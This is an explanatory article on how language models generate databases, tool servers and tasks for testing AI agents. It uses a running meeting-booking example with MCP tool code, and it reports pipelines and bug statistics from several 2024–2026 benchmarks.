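# LLM-generated databases and tool servers as test environments for AI agents

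## What a simulated tool environment is and why evaluators generate them

A simulated tool environment is a resettable stand-in for real software, and developers use it to test AI agents. It consists of a stored state, tools that read or change that state, and tasks. An agent is a language model that works on a task, such as booking a meeting or refunding an order, over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Until about 2025, developers mostly tested agents on live services or handwritten replicas. Now a language model often writes the replica's database, contents, tools and tasks. In some designs, a model simulates the software while the agent runs.

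### Tool calls, tool servers and state

A language model only produces text. To act on anything outside the conversation, it writes a tool call, which names a function and supplies values for its inputs in a fixed format. An ordinary program reads the call, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. A tool server is a program that provides an agent with a set of these functions.

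Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic released it in 2024 because every new data source had needed its own custom connection, according to the company's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. MCP's *Architecture overview* describes how an agent's software finds and uses tools. The software sends a `tools/list` request to get each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which sets out the permitted inputs and their types. It then sends a `tools/call` request to run a tool. If the call fails for a reason the agent could fix, such as a badly formatted date, the MCP specification has the server return the error as a tool result so that the model can correct itself and try again.

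The standard has spread fast, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. It appeals to evaluators because a server backed by an invented database can look the same to an agent as one backed by a company's real records.

State is everything the environment stores between calls, usually the contents of a database. The database schema, which is different from a tool's input schema, defines the tables, their fields and the links between them. A foreign key is a field that must point to an existing record in another table.

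A small meeting-booking world will serve as the example throughout. It is a cut-down relative of the Tencent Meeting domain that Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *E-Bench*, built with 13 tables and about 29,000 rows. This one has five tables:

| Table | Fields | Foreign keys |
|---|---|---|
| departments | department_id, name | none |
| employees | employee_id, name, department_id | department_id → departments |
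| rooms | room_id, name, capacity | none |
| meetings | meeting_id, title, room_id, start, end | room_id → rooms |
| participants | meeting_id, employee_id | meeting_id → meetings, employee_id → employees |

The agent has four tools: `search_rooms`, `list_meetings`, `create_meeting` and `add_participant`. Suppose a user asks it to book a room on Tuesday from 10:00 to 11:00 for everyone who was at Monday's budget review, to title the meeting "Budget follow-up" and to invite them all. The database holds three rooms: R1 seats two people, R2 seats six and R3 seats twelve. Employees E4, E9 and E12 attended the review, and another meeting already occupies R2 on Tuesday at ten. The request mentions none of this. The agent has to list Monday's meetings to learn who was there, then search for a free room with at least three seats, which leaves only R3. Then it can write something like this (without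 the protocol's routine metadata):

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_meeting",
            "arguments": {"title": "Budget follow-up",
                          "room_id": "R3",
                          "start": "Tue 10:00",
                          "end": "Tue 11:00"}}}
```

The server adds a row to the meetings table and returns a new identifier, say M22. The agent then calls `add_participant` three times, each time pairing M22 with one employee. The completed task adds four rows in total. If the agent had made up an employee E99, the database would have rejected that row because of the foreign key.

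Since its July 2026 version, MCP has been a "stateless" protocol, which means that a server may not rely on information from earlier requests over the same connection. The environment still has state, which is stored in the database, and the agent links its calls by passing identifiers such as M22 from one to the next.

### The formal definition

Researchers usually define an environment in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Stripped down for tool use, an environment has five parts:

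- S, the set of possible states
- A, the set of possible actions, here tool calls with their arguments
- O, the set of possible observations, here tool responses
- T, the transition function, which takes a state and an action and gives a new state and an observation: T(s, a) = (s′, o)
- R, a success test for each task

A run begins in a known state s₀. The agent never sees s₀ or any later state directly. It chooses each action based on the history so far, (u, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), which consists of the user's request u followed by the agent's own calls and the responses to them. When the agent stops, R compares what the run produced with what the task required. This makes the environment a partially observable Markov decision process. It is Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and action, and partially observable because the agent sees only parts of the state, through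 its tools. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version, in which transitions can be random and a discount factor, which matters mainly in training, makes later rewards count for less.

*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) maps these abstract parts onto the software in its generated environments, where the database supplies S, the tool interface supplies A, O and T, and the checking code supplies R. In the meeting world, `search_rooms` and `create_meeting` both return an observation, but only `create_meeting` changes the state, by adding a row. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle that any function call is either a read or a write on some underlying database. Generated environments rely heavily on this principle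 because it reduces imitating a piece of software to writing a schema and some functions over it. The principle fits a booking system very well but a web search engine less well, because the search engine's "database" is the whole web, which nobody can write out.

Evaluators deliberately hide parts of the simulated environment from the agent. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a test built around customer-service software, lets the agent see the conversation, the tool results, and the instructions and tool descriptions currently open to it. It hides the raw database, the simulated user's private instructions and the success criteria. If the agent could read the database's participants table directly, it would not need to work out which meeting to look up.

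A tester wants to see the service's stored state as well as the agent's reply and actions. Banerjee and colleagues recorded a run in which the agent's reply, its actions and their order all passed inspection, but a $15.50 checkout had gone through twice and left the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Only a check of the stored state caught the error. Someone testing against another company's live service usually can't make that check.

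### Why live services make poor test beds

Live services change, so an agent's score on live tools depends partly on how well those tools are working at the time. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) gathered 53,190 functions from RapidAPI, a marketplace for application programming interfaces (APIs, the functions that one program offers to others), and built their benchmark, ToolBench, on the 16,464 that remained after they removed unreliable ones. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) called those APIs some months later for *StableToolBench*, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. That figure somewhat overstates the decay, since some of the failures came from errors in ToolBench's copy of the documentation. Guo and colleagues also reran four published methods with the original settings, and all four scored noticeably lower than ToolBench had reported, partly because the automatic grader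 was erratic. To isolate the effect of the APIs, they used a steadier grader and disabled 10%, 20% and 50% of a set of working tools, and scores fell substantially. Besides endpoints going offline, *ParaTool* (2026) lists quota limits and changes in response format among the ways that live APIs drift.

A common protocol does not fully solve this problem. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) presented MCP as a stable, unified interface that overcomes the instability of older APIs. MCP does standardise how an agent makes requests, but the service behind the server can still change, and so can the protocol. The July 2026 version dropped the opening handshake and the session identifiers that some servers had relied on.

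The next problem is resetting the system between runs, which is probably the worst problem for tests that change data. Suppose the meeting task runs three times on a real booking system. The first attempt books R3, so the second faces a different and perhaps impossible task. Somebody would have to cancel the booking between runs, and the invitations would already have gone out. Zheng and colleagues could give every attempt a fresh copy of the database because they owned it.

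One reason evaluators simulate tools is that some mistakes can't be undone. *Position* (2026), which ran its experiments in a simulated world of everyday apps, notes that an agent there could not spend real money or spam real people with email. The concern was more acute for *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tested whether agents would leak private data. It ran most of its tool servers locally, with customisable data and no internet access.

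Cost is another reason to simulate tools. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) notes that the hosted MCP servers it used are free only up to a limit, and it adds a language model that can imitate them. *ParaAgent* (2026) cites cost, instability and privacy risk as reasons for avoiding live APIs. Privacy is a problem when testing a calendar agent, for example, because the test needs realistic calendars and real ones contain people's personal information.

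Limited API access also skews what a live test can cover. Many services have no public API, and *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) observes that the readily accessible APIs are often simple and read-only. A benchmark built from these APIs will tend to test lookups more than actions that change data, which cause the serious failures.

### Why hand-built replicas do not scale

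Copying a service by hand avoids most of these problems but takes a lot of work. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) designed the schemas, tools and rules for two customer-service domains, a shop and an airline, themselves. They wrote each tool as a deterministic Python function, so the same call in the same state always gives the same result. A language model helped generate the records. Writing the tasks was slow because each needed exactly one correct outcome. The team drafted an instruction, ran an agent, read the transcript, removed any ambiguity and repeated the process. They ran each retail task more than 40 times to find the faulty ones. The published benchmark has 165 tasks.

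AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, is much larger. According to *ProST* (2025), it imitates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Amazon and Spotify, through 457 APIs and 101 database tables with about 370,000 rows. Its engine has 1,780 unit tests (automatic checks on individual pieces of code). Few teams have the resources to build something like this for every domain they care about.

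How much the shortage of environments matters depends on their purpose. Wang and colleagues consider two well-known hand-built sets, with three and five environments, far too small, but their concern is training agents, which requires many environments. Yao and colleagues took nearly the opposite view for evaluation, arguing that a small set of careful tasks can reveal a good deal when repeated many times. A company testing a single product needs only one good replica of it.

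Covering many domains matters when evaluators want to compare models in general. Muse Glimmer 30B ranked twelfth of sixteen models overall in Banerjee and colleagues' results, but first on customer support, the hardest of their nine domains. Its rank on a benchmark with only one or two domains could depend heavily on which ones were chosen.

Generating environments is cheap by comparison. Wang and colleagues report model fees of $57.09 per hundred samples for their whole pipeline, or about $0.57 per environment. This excludes the cost of checking whether the environments are any good.

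### The four families

Nearly all test environments for tool-using agents belong to one of four families, or mix them. The families differ in where the transition function comes from.

**Live tools** call the real service, so they have the highest fidelity. But their responses change over time, they cost money to use, and they can seldom be reset.

**Hand-built replicas** run on code that people wrote and checked. A careful team can get the rules right and make sure each task has a fair answer. Few exist, and they cover only the domains people have had time to replicate.

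**Generated code-backed environments** also run on ordinary code over a stored database, but a language model wrote the code and the data. They reset instantly and behave the same way each time, and a developer can make a thousand of them. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* objects that environments invented freely by a model are often alike and lack functional difficulty. A generated tool can also have bugs that make it consistently wrong. The approach works only for software that somebody can specify as a program.

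**Model-simulated tools** use a language model instead of a program to answer the agent's calls. The model reads the tool's description and the call, then writes a plausible response. This approach can cover almost any documented tool, including search engines and other services too large to rebuild in code. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes this as trading determinism for generality. The weakness is in keeping track of earlier changes. Once the agent has booked R3 for Tuesday at ten, a later `search_rooms` for that hour must leave R3 out. In a code-backed environment, a correct database query guarantees this. A simulating model has to find the earlier booking in the conversation record and keep every later response consistent with it. Each response also requires running the model.

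These categories can overlap. Guo and colleagues built a server that first looked for a stored response from an earlier call, then tried the real API, and used a model to generate a response only if both failed. The data-leakage evaluation combined published server code with made-up contents.

### From live APIs to generated worlds

These families appeared in rough order. In the first wave, in 2023, ToolLLM used the open market for APIs to achieve scale, and building its dataset took 469,585 real calls. Other early benchmarks, such as API-Bank, used small artificial toolsets for stability. ToolEmu already used a language model to imitate tools and expose safety risks, and in 2024 StableToolBench used simulation to stabilize a benchmark whose live tools were failing.

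The hand-built stateful benchmarks came next. τ-bench and AppWorld, which both appeared in 2024, checked the state of the database after the agent finished, whereas earlier tests had largely checked whether the agent made sensible calls or gave a good answer. ToolSandbox, a benchmark of the same generation by Lu, Holleis and colleagues, combined stateful tools with a simulated user and graded each run by milestones (events that had to happen) and minefields (events that must not happen).

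Work by Fang and colleagues in 2025 marks the shift from writing environments by hand to generating them. They started from more than 30,000 existing API descriptions, linked tools with similar parameters, and clustered them into over 1,000 domains. For each domain they then generated a database structure and Python code for the tools. They also ran the method on the domains of τ-bench and, after reading the output, judged it highly consistent with the hand-written original, but they give no measured rate.

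Wang and colleagues' February 2026 pipeline starts from a hundred popular domain names rather than from existing APIs. It has a model expand them into 1,000 scenarios, then writes the tasks, schema, data, tools and checking code for each one, in that order. It produced 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks, but each environment contains fairly little data. The average is 18.5 tables and 129 records, or about seven records per table compared with thousands in AppWorld, so an agent could often read a whole table in one call.

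More recent sets are also deeper. Each of E-Bench's three domains has between 18,000 and 30,000 rows. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (October 2026) describes 64 generated apps with a total of 10,472 APIs, more than half of which write to the state. The median app has 144 APIs, about a third as many as all of AppWorld. The newest benchmarks still involve human work. CRM-Agent-Bench, also from October 2026, runs on synthetic records, but many of its 555 tasks derive from applications that its makers developed and reviewed with practitioners.

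## Generating the schema and filling the database

A generated environment starts as a short description, such as "a meeting-booking service for a company with several departments". A language model turns this into a schema, then generates enough rows to make the tables worth querying. Pipelines differ mostly in the order of the work and in what information the model has when it writes.

### Choosing the tables

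The first step is to decide what kinds of things the database will keep records about. *AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) calls these entities and gives the model explicit tests for choosing them. An entity must be specific enough to have meaningful attributes but broad enough to reuse in related domains, so "Student" passes, while "Person" is too vague and "MiddleSchoolStudent" too narrow. It must exist on its own, so the pipeline treats "Enrollment", which needs both a student and a course, as a relationship between them. It must also mean the same thing across domains, which excludes "TicketType" because a ticket means different things to an airline and a help desk.

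Employees and rooms in the meeting world are entities by these tests. A row in the participants table makes no sense without a meeting and an employee, so it records a relationship.

### Task-first design

Wang and colleagues' pipeline, Agent World Model, uses tasks as the specification for its environments. It writes ten user tasks for each scenario, then prompts a model for the smallest schema that makes all ten possible. A task about cancelling an order implies an orders table with a status column. If no task involves suppliers, the schema has no suppliers table. The prompt also excludes login fields, because the tasks assume the user has already signed in.

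The model writes the schema as SQL statements for SQLite, a small database engine that stores each database in one file. The pipeline runs the statements in isolation. When one fails, a separate model call condenses the error message into a short diagnosis, and the pipeline adds it to the original prompt for another attempt. A schema passes if fewer than 10% of its tables fail.

The model then works out what each task requires and writes records that meet those conditions, so a task about updating stock gets at least one product with stock above zero. The pipeline inserts the records in an order that respects the foreign keys and again accepts a failure rate of up to 10%. It allows five retries at each stage. If no attempt meets the limit, it keeps the one with the lowest error rate and moves on.

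With GPT-5 as the generator, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 88.3% for schemas and 88.2% for data, with an average of 1.12 tries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% on both, and the open-weight Qwen3.5 reached 79% for schemas and 97% for data. Success means only that enough of the statements ran, so in an average environment a dozen inserts could fail without triggering a retry, and one of them might have added the only record that some task depends on. Wang and colleagues accepted the 10% tolerance for failures to save money, and they acknowledge that a stricter limit would improve quality.

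*Agent World Model* also had two models score 100 environments from 1 to 5 for "data alignment". GPT-5.1 gave an average of 4.04 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 4.84. For a rival pipeline, *EnvScaler* (2026), they gave 3.73 and 4.11. Both judges rated Agent World Model higher, but their scores for it differed by 0.80, which is more than the gap either judge found between the two pipelines, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

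### Domain-first design

Zheng and colleagues worked in the opposite order for E-Bench. They built one populated database for each product before writing any tasks, then used each database for more than a hundred tasks. They object that data made for a single task is often incomplete. An agent may follow a link in a record and get nothing back because the generator never created the related records.

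*AgentOmnia* (Jiang, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei Cloud project with 5,018 environments, also avoids limiting schemas to what a task needs. It first filters out candidate domains that are too broad to model coherently, such as a generic "enterprise management system", or so narrow that they support only isolated tasks. A model then does two rounds of web research to find the entities that a real system in each domain would store. It removes implausible fields and adds common ones that are missing. The average environment has 13.3 entities with a total of 77.3 attributes.

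Task-first schemas are not noticeably smaller than these. Wang and colleagues' environments have more tables on average than any of E-Bench's three, which have 12 to 16. Ten varied tasks evidently require most of the kinds of data a service would store. But Wang and colleagues' databases hold only a hundred-odd records, while E-Bench's hold many thousands.

The number of rows affects how many ways an agent can go wrong. Suppose a generator wrote the meeting world only for the task of booking the budget follow-up. It would need only one budget review on Monday, three attendees and a free room of the right size, so an agent that listed Monday's meetings would see a single candidate. In a domain-first world, Monday might have forty meetings, including a "Budget review prep" with different attendees. The agent could then make mistakes that a tester would want to know about, such as stopping after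 the first page of results, choosing the wrong meeting or inviting the wrong one of two employees with the same name.

The larger world also makes it easier to write an unfair task. If two meetings on Monday are called "Budget review", a user's request about that meeting has two defensible answers. The task writer has to inspect the database to notice this, whereas a task-first generator can create only one such meeting. Domain-first design is probably better for evaluation, provided somebody does this inspection. Task-first design is attractive for training, where a developer can tolerate some thin environments in exchange for variety.

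### Shared schemas with rows for each task

Many pipelines combine the two orders by fixing the schema for the whole domain first and writing the rows later. *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang et al., 2025) initially generates only the names of the state's attributes, then fills in their values when it creates a task, so that the values are consistent with the task. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) samples a chain of tools that a task could use, generates a user and a scenario around it, and derives the database contents from the scenario.

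Rows written for a task can still include distractions. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* describes SynthAPI, a pipeline that starts with the minimum data a task needs. For "buy a red mug", that means a red mug and the user's account details. This minimum has a median of 59 rows. The pipeline then adds batches of data the task doesn't need, which might include other mugs. Its developers trained agents on tasks with different amounts of this extra data, and found that adding more of it helped more as the training budget increased. This is evidence about training, but it suggests that clutter adds to the difficulty of a tool task.

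*AgentOmnia* adds clutter more deliberately. Its initial states can include:

- several plausible candidates for the same role
- records that look relevant but have the wrong status
- candidates that tie on the main criterion or fall close to a threshold
- evidence spread over several linked records
- past records that the agent has to count or average.

In the meeting world, a room with exactly three seats would be a threshold case. Planted distractors let the tester choose which mistakes an agent can make, and so measure particular weaknesses. A large shared world gives the tester less control but can expose mistakes that nobody planned for.

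*ToolSpace* (2026) raises a different objection, that building the environment first determines which tools can work together before anyone has written a task. Its method instead looks for combinations of tools that have worked together in actual runs, and creates databases only when it needs them.

### How the environment stores its state

The storage format determines which errors the software catches automatically. A relational database such as SQLite can reject a duplicate identifier or a broken foreign key, whether the row comes from the generator, a repair script or an agent during a test. SQLite checks foreign keys only if the program turns this on, which is easy to forget.

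Cai and colleagues represent the state as a list of key-value pairs, such as ("project_id", "P0001"). A programmer or a model can write the tools as soon as the keys exist, because the code depends on the state's structure, not its values. The format is easy to extend, but it doesn't ensure that "P0001" is a real project, so other code has to check that.

Xu and colleagues use typed Python objects defined with Pydantic, a library that checks data against declared types. If a room's capacity must be a whole number, Pydantic will reject "twelve". A type check can confirm that a room identifier is text, but not that the room exists. Pydantic's standard methods for loading and saving also make it easy to give each run a separate copy of the state.

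*AgentOmnia* stores records in Python dictionaries with type annotations, which Python does not enforce at runtime. In its healthcare registry example, a clinic's status is a string, and the function that lists an insurer's partnerships needs its own check that the insurer exists. The pipeline therefore tests each starting state separately for wrong types, values outside a fixed set of options and inconsistent references between records. *EnvScaler* stores its state in the attributes of a Python class. A model writes the domain's rules alongside the state definition so that the tool code can apply them.

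A database that enforces constraints, such as foreign keys, makes some faults more visible. Wang and colleagues attributed 14% of the bugs they inspected in their environments to tool operations that conflicted with such constraints. In a looser storage format, some of those operations would have succeeded and stored bad data.

### Where the details come from

The easiest source for a schema is the generating model's own knowledge. Agent World Model starts with little more than the names of popular websites, and the model that builds SynthAPI's apps has no internet access. The resulting schema reflects what the model has learned about typical software, which may be enough for a shop or a calendar but is a weaker basis for an unusual internal system.

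Public tool documentation gives the model a more reliable starting point. *WEFT* (2026) combines it with business requirements to define the tools, then has an agent examine the complete set and infer which records the tools share and which tools read or write each record. The pipeline derives the database schema from these relationships. If tests later reveal a structural error, it revises the schema as well as the code. However, documentation describes a service's inputs and outputs and can omit rules that the service applies internally. For example, the description of `create_meeting` would list a room, a start time and an end time, but might not mention that the company limits bookings to two hours.

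Web research can fill some of these gaps. Xu and colleagues' search agent looks for types of services missing from the existing collection, then retrieves API documentation, technical reports and usage examples. This makes the schema more realistic, but a model still invents the records.

*Agent-World* (2026) takes data from the web as well. Its themes come from the published specifications of MCP servers, tool documentation and industrial product requirement documents. For each theme m, a research agent with a search engine, a browser, a code compiler and file tools collects structured data and saves it as a database. A single pass often produces something small and simple, so the pipeline repeats the research:

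D⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾(m) = φ(D⁽ⁿ⁾(m), m, T)

Here D⁽ⁿ⁾(m) is the database after n rounds of expansion, T is the set of research tools, and φ is another round in which the agent enlarges and enriches the database. The project produced 1,978 environments.

Real data helps most where the real service's records are public, as with product catalogues or timetables. Attendance lists for internal meetings aren't published, so a meeting environment needs invented records. Public facts can also weaken a test because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, an agent may already know them from its training, so a correct answer does not show that it can find information with tools. Invented details, such as the capacity of a fictional room, avoid this problem because the agent can't already know them.

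### Graph-guided filling

If a model writes a large database in one go, it will refer to records that do not exist. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by controlling the order in which the model fills the tables and how it inserts each row. They call the method graph-guided database filling. It works roughly like this:

```text
draw an arrow from parent table to child table for each foreign key
create the empty tables and switch on the key checks
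repeat until every table is full:
    choose an empty table whose parents are all full
    if it has no parents:
        the model writes rows from the schema and domain context
    otherwise, for each row of a parent table:
        show the model that row and some records it could link to
        let the model search the database for more candidates
        the model inserts child rows through a tool
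        the database accepts or rejects each row
run the validation and repair scripts
```

The arrows form the table-dependency graph. A topological order puts every parent table before its children. In the meeting world, departments and rooms have no foreign keys, so they come first. Employees depend on departments and meetings depend on rooms, so those two tables come next, in either order. The participants table comes last because it depends on both employees and meetings.

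A topological order exists only if the arrows never form a loop. Suppose the departments table had a manager field that pointed to employees. Each table would then have to be filled before the other. The usual solution is to insert the departments with the manager field empty, add the employees, and then fill in the managers.

The model begins with departments D1 (Finance) and D2 (Design), and the three rooms. It then takes the departments one at a time. Given D1, it writes employees E4 and E9, and given D2, it writes E12. It does the same with the rooms. For R3 it writes meeting M17, "Budget review", on Monday from 14:00 to 15:00. For R2 it writes M18, "Design sync", on Tuesday from 10:00 to 11:00, which will later be an obstacle for the agent.

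The participants table has two parent tables, meetings and employees, much as a table in E-Bench's music database links playlists to songs. E-Bench gives the model one playlist at a time with a sample of songs, and lets it run read-only searches for others. The equivalent here is to give the model meeting M17 and a sample of employees. Since the meeting is about a budget, the model searches for more finance staff if it needs them, then inserts (M17, E4), (M17, E9) and (M17, E12).

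The model can add rows only through insertion tools, so the database checks every row before accepting it. The system retrieves only the records relevant to the current step. This keeps the prompts short as the database grows, but they still contain enough information for the model to make a child row fit its parent.

E-Bench's three finished databases have 41 tables, 345 columns, 69 foreign-key relations and 76,317 rows in total. The Tencent Meeting database is the largest and includes 995 employees.

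### Valid rows that make no sense

Foreign-key checks catch only one kind of mistake. Suppose the model tries to add these two meetings:

| Proposed row | Foreign-key check | Semantic check |
|---|---|---|
| M19, "Hiring sync", R7, Wed 14:00 to Wed 15:00 | Rejects it, because there is no room R7 | Not needed |
| M20, "Hiring sync", R2, Wed 15:00 to Wed 14:00 | Accepts it, because R2 exists | Flags it, because the meeting ends before it starts |

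M20 could invalidate a test without anyone noticing. To check whether R2 is free on Wednesday from 14:00 to 15:00, `search_rooms` would normally look for a meeting that starts before 15:00 and ends after 14:00. M20 does neither, so the tool would list the room as free.

After filling the tables, Zheng and colleagues run validation and repair scripts that look for times in the wrong order, totals that do not match the underlying records and status fields that contradict other data. The scripts are ordinary programs, so they apply the same rules to every row. A database can also enforce some of these rules when a row is inserted. For example, a constraint that each meeting must end after it starts would have rejected M20. Rules that involve several rows or tables, such as a ban on double-booking or a limit on attendance, usually need a script or a more complex database rule.

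A repair can also introduce a new problem. The obvious way to fix M20 is to swap its times, so that it runs from 14:00 to 15:00. If another meeting, M21, is already in R2 at that hour, the swap double-books the room. A double-booking check run before the repair would miss this, for the same reason that `search_rooms` did, so the scripts need to correct the times before checking for clashes. Swapping the times is still a guess, since the correct times might be 15:00 to 16:00.

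### What integrity checks cannot guarantee

A database can pass all these checks and still look nothing like a real one. For example, every meeting could last exactly an hour and have four participants, and every room could be equally popular. Checking one row at a time cannot detect this, because each row is plausible and only the frequencies are wrong. A database's small size can also limit its realism. E-Bench's music database has only 54 users, so no song can have more than 54 listeners, and the gap between hits and obscure tracks cannot resemble that of a service with millions of users.

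Correlations between records are also hard to reproduce. Graph-guided filling should reproduce some of them, because the model is given a meeting's title when it chooses the participants. But it chooses them one meeting at a time, without ensuring that each employee's whole week is plausible, so employee E4 might attend thirty meetings and E9 only one. A script can detect that E4's meetings overlap, but it needs some information about real employees to check whether E4's workload is typical.

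Generated data can also be too clean to contain duplicates. A real company might have the same supplier in its database twice, under slightly different names. Unique identifiers do not prevent this, since each copy has its own, but a model generating varied and consistent records is unlikely to produce such a pair. A test without duplicates will not show whether an agent notices them before it sends a payment.

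Real databases also have a history. People reschedule meetings, departments change their names, and employees leave while their old bookings remain. A generator that writes each table once produces a snapshot, which contains only the past events that the model happened to generate. *AgentOmnia* adds historical records for the agent to count or compare, but it does so to make tasks harder. Some real systems also contain the orphan records that E-Bench rules out, left behind when an old program deleted a parent row without its children. An agent tested only on orphan-free data gets no practice handling them.

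## Generating the tools as executable code

An agent accesses the database only through tools, so a pipeline that has a schema and records still needs functions to read and change the records. The pipeline selects which tools to offer, specifies their inputs and outputs, writes the code that implements them, and runs that code as a tool server. A faulty tool can be harder to notice than a faulty record because it may return a plausible answer.

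### Choosing the tools

To design the tools, Wang and colleagues' pipeline, Agent World Model, gives a language model the ten tasks and the finished database schema, and prompts it for the smallest set of operations that makes every task possible. The operations are supposed to be atomic, meaning several small tools instead of one that does a whole job.

How much each tool does affects how hard the test is. In the meeting world, `create_meeting` and `add_participant` leave the agent to work out whom to invite. A `book_follow_up` tool that copied the participants from an earlier meeting would remove this difficulty. Some generated tools come close to this. One of the 45 tools in Agent World Model's imitation of Spotify returns a user's most-played tracks over a chosen number of months, grouped by genre, which looks tailored to a single request.

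The tools also treat every caller as user 1. This keeps the interface simple, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents get no direct training in access control. A test built the same way would provide only weak evidence of whether an agent respects permissions.

Pipelines that draw on documentation produce smaller toolsets than Agent World Model, which averages 35 tools per environment. *WEFT* has 64,755 tools on 8,172 servers, or about eight per server, and Xu and colleagues' EnvFactory has 842 in 85 environments, or about ten each.

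### One tool in full

A complete specification of `create_meeting` might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | Books a room and creates a meeting. Invite people separately with `add_participant`. |
| Arguments | `title` and `room_id` (text), `start` and `end` (day and time) |
| Preconditions | The room exists, the end is later than the start, and no other meeting in the room overlaps |
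| Effect on the state | Adds one row to the meetings table |
| Response | The new `meeting_id` |
| Errors | "No room R7", "End must be after start", "M18 occupies R2 until Tue 11:00" |

The code behind it is short. Here `db` stands for whatever library talks to the database:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def create_meeting(title: str, room_id: str, start: str, end: str) -> dict:
    """Books a room and creates a meeting.
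    Invite people separately with add_participant."""
    if end <= start:
        raise ToolError("End must be after start")
    if db.get("rooms", room_id) is None:
        raise ToolError(f"No room {room_id}")
    for m in db.find("meetings", room_id=room_id):
        if m.start < end and m.end > start:
            raise ToolError(f"{m.meeting_id} occupies {room_id} until {m.end}")
    meeting_id = db.insert("meetings", title=title, room_id=room_id,
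                           start=start, end=end)
    return {"meeting_id": meeting_id}
```

The first line registers the function as an MCP tool. The server can then build the tool's entry in its `tools/list` response from the function's name, the types of its arguments and the text in triple quotes. The agent sees that entry but not the code, so it may learn of a precondition only by violating it. The wording of the error message therefore affects how hard the task is. An agent that reads "M18 occupies R2 until Tue 11:00" can try another room, while one that reads "Internal Server Error" has to guess what went wrong.

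### Writing the server

Agent World Model generates the tools in two steps because an environment may need more than 3,000 lines of code. In pilot experiments, models that wrote the code for 30 or more tools directly often produced inconsistent interfaces. The first step therefore produces only a specification, which lists each tool's name, purpose, typed inputs and response format, and the tables and fields it needs. The second step turns the specification and the database schema into one Python file, averaging about 2,000 lines. If the specification and schema conflict, the model is instructed to follow the schema.

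Wang and colleagues report these figures for the whole pipeline, with GPT-5 as the generator:

| Stage | Success | Average trials | Cost per 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | not reported | not reported | $0.43 |
| Tasks | not reported | not reported | $0.56 |
| Database schema | 88.3% | 1.12 | $3.59 |
| Sample data | 88.2% | 1.12 | $13.75 |
| Tool specification | not reported | not reported | $23.74 |
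| Server code | 86.8% | 1.13 | $12.81 |
| Checking code | not reported | not reported | $2.21 |

The two tool steps account for 64% of the total cost, and the specification costs nearly twice as much as the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 99% on server code and Qwen3.5 reached 77%.

The test behind these success rates is easy to pass. The pipeline starts the server, sends a health check and requests the list of tools. If all three steps work, the code passes, even though the test hasn't called any of the environment's tools. If a step fails, the pipeline retries as it does for the schema.

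A server must also keep simultaneous runs separate. During training, Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 servers at once, each with its own copy of the database. *WEFT* saves memory by letting compatible runs share a process while each keeps a private database. Sharing a process is safe only if the tool code stores nothing in it. If `create_meeting` kept a list of bookings in a global variable, one agent's booking could block another's. *WEFT* therefore scans the code for such side effects and gives riskier servers stronger isolation.

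### Bugs in servers that start correctly

Wang and colleagues had the two models that scored data alignment also look for bugs in each pipeline's environments:

| | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with a bug (GPT-5.1 / Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 74% / 83% | 88% / 83% |
| Bugs per environment | 4.13 / 2.70 | 1.82 / 2.21 |
| Blocked tasks | 14.0% / 11.5% | 57.1% / 46.8% |

Agent World Model has 35 tools per environment and roughly one bug for every eight or thirteen tools. The figure depends on which model counted the bugs, so the counts are rough. For a test, the share of blocked tasks matters more than the number of bugs, because if bugs block 14% of a benchmark's tasks, even a perfect agent can complete only 86%. EnvScaler had fewer bugs per environment but far more blocked tasks.

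Based on manual inspection, Agent World Model attributes 44% of its bugs to unhandled edge cases in the input, such as missing checks for empty or out-of-range values. The prompt for the server code probably contributed to this, since it prohibits error handling and any validation beyond type checks, and makes running code the priority. Under those rules, `create_meeting` would shrink to its last few lines. The foreign key would still stop a booking in the nonexistent room R7, though the agent might see only a generic server error. A booking in R2 on Tuesday at ten would succeed and double-book the room, and the agent would get the same kind of response as for a correct booking.

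The `create_playlist` tool from the Spotify imitation has a similar gap. Its description says each user's playlist names are unique, but the abridged code in the paper inserts the new playlist without checking for an existing one with that name. Unless the database enforces the rule, a user could create two playlists named "Road trip".

During training, about 4% of runs hit an environment error. That figure leaves out silent mistakes like the double-booking, because the tool reports success.

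### Calling every tool before accepting it

Xu and colleagues test the tools themselves. In EnvFactory, one agent writes the code and a test agent checks it against four criteria:

1. The tool interfaces match the names, descriptions and input formats in the specification.
2. Every tool imports and runs.
3. Its results match the expected behaviour.
4. The database changes correctly after each call.

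The test agent first loads an invented starting state. If that fails unexpectedly, it stops, because later results would mean little. Otherwise it designs two or three calls for each tool, covering normal inputs and, where relevant, boundary values and invalid inputs. Rejecting invalid data correctly counts as a pass. The agent then saves the state and compares it with the starting state plus the changes it expected. For `create_meeting`, the saved state should contain one new meeting and otherwise match the starting state.

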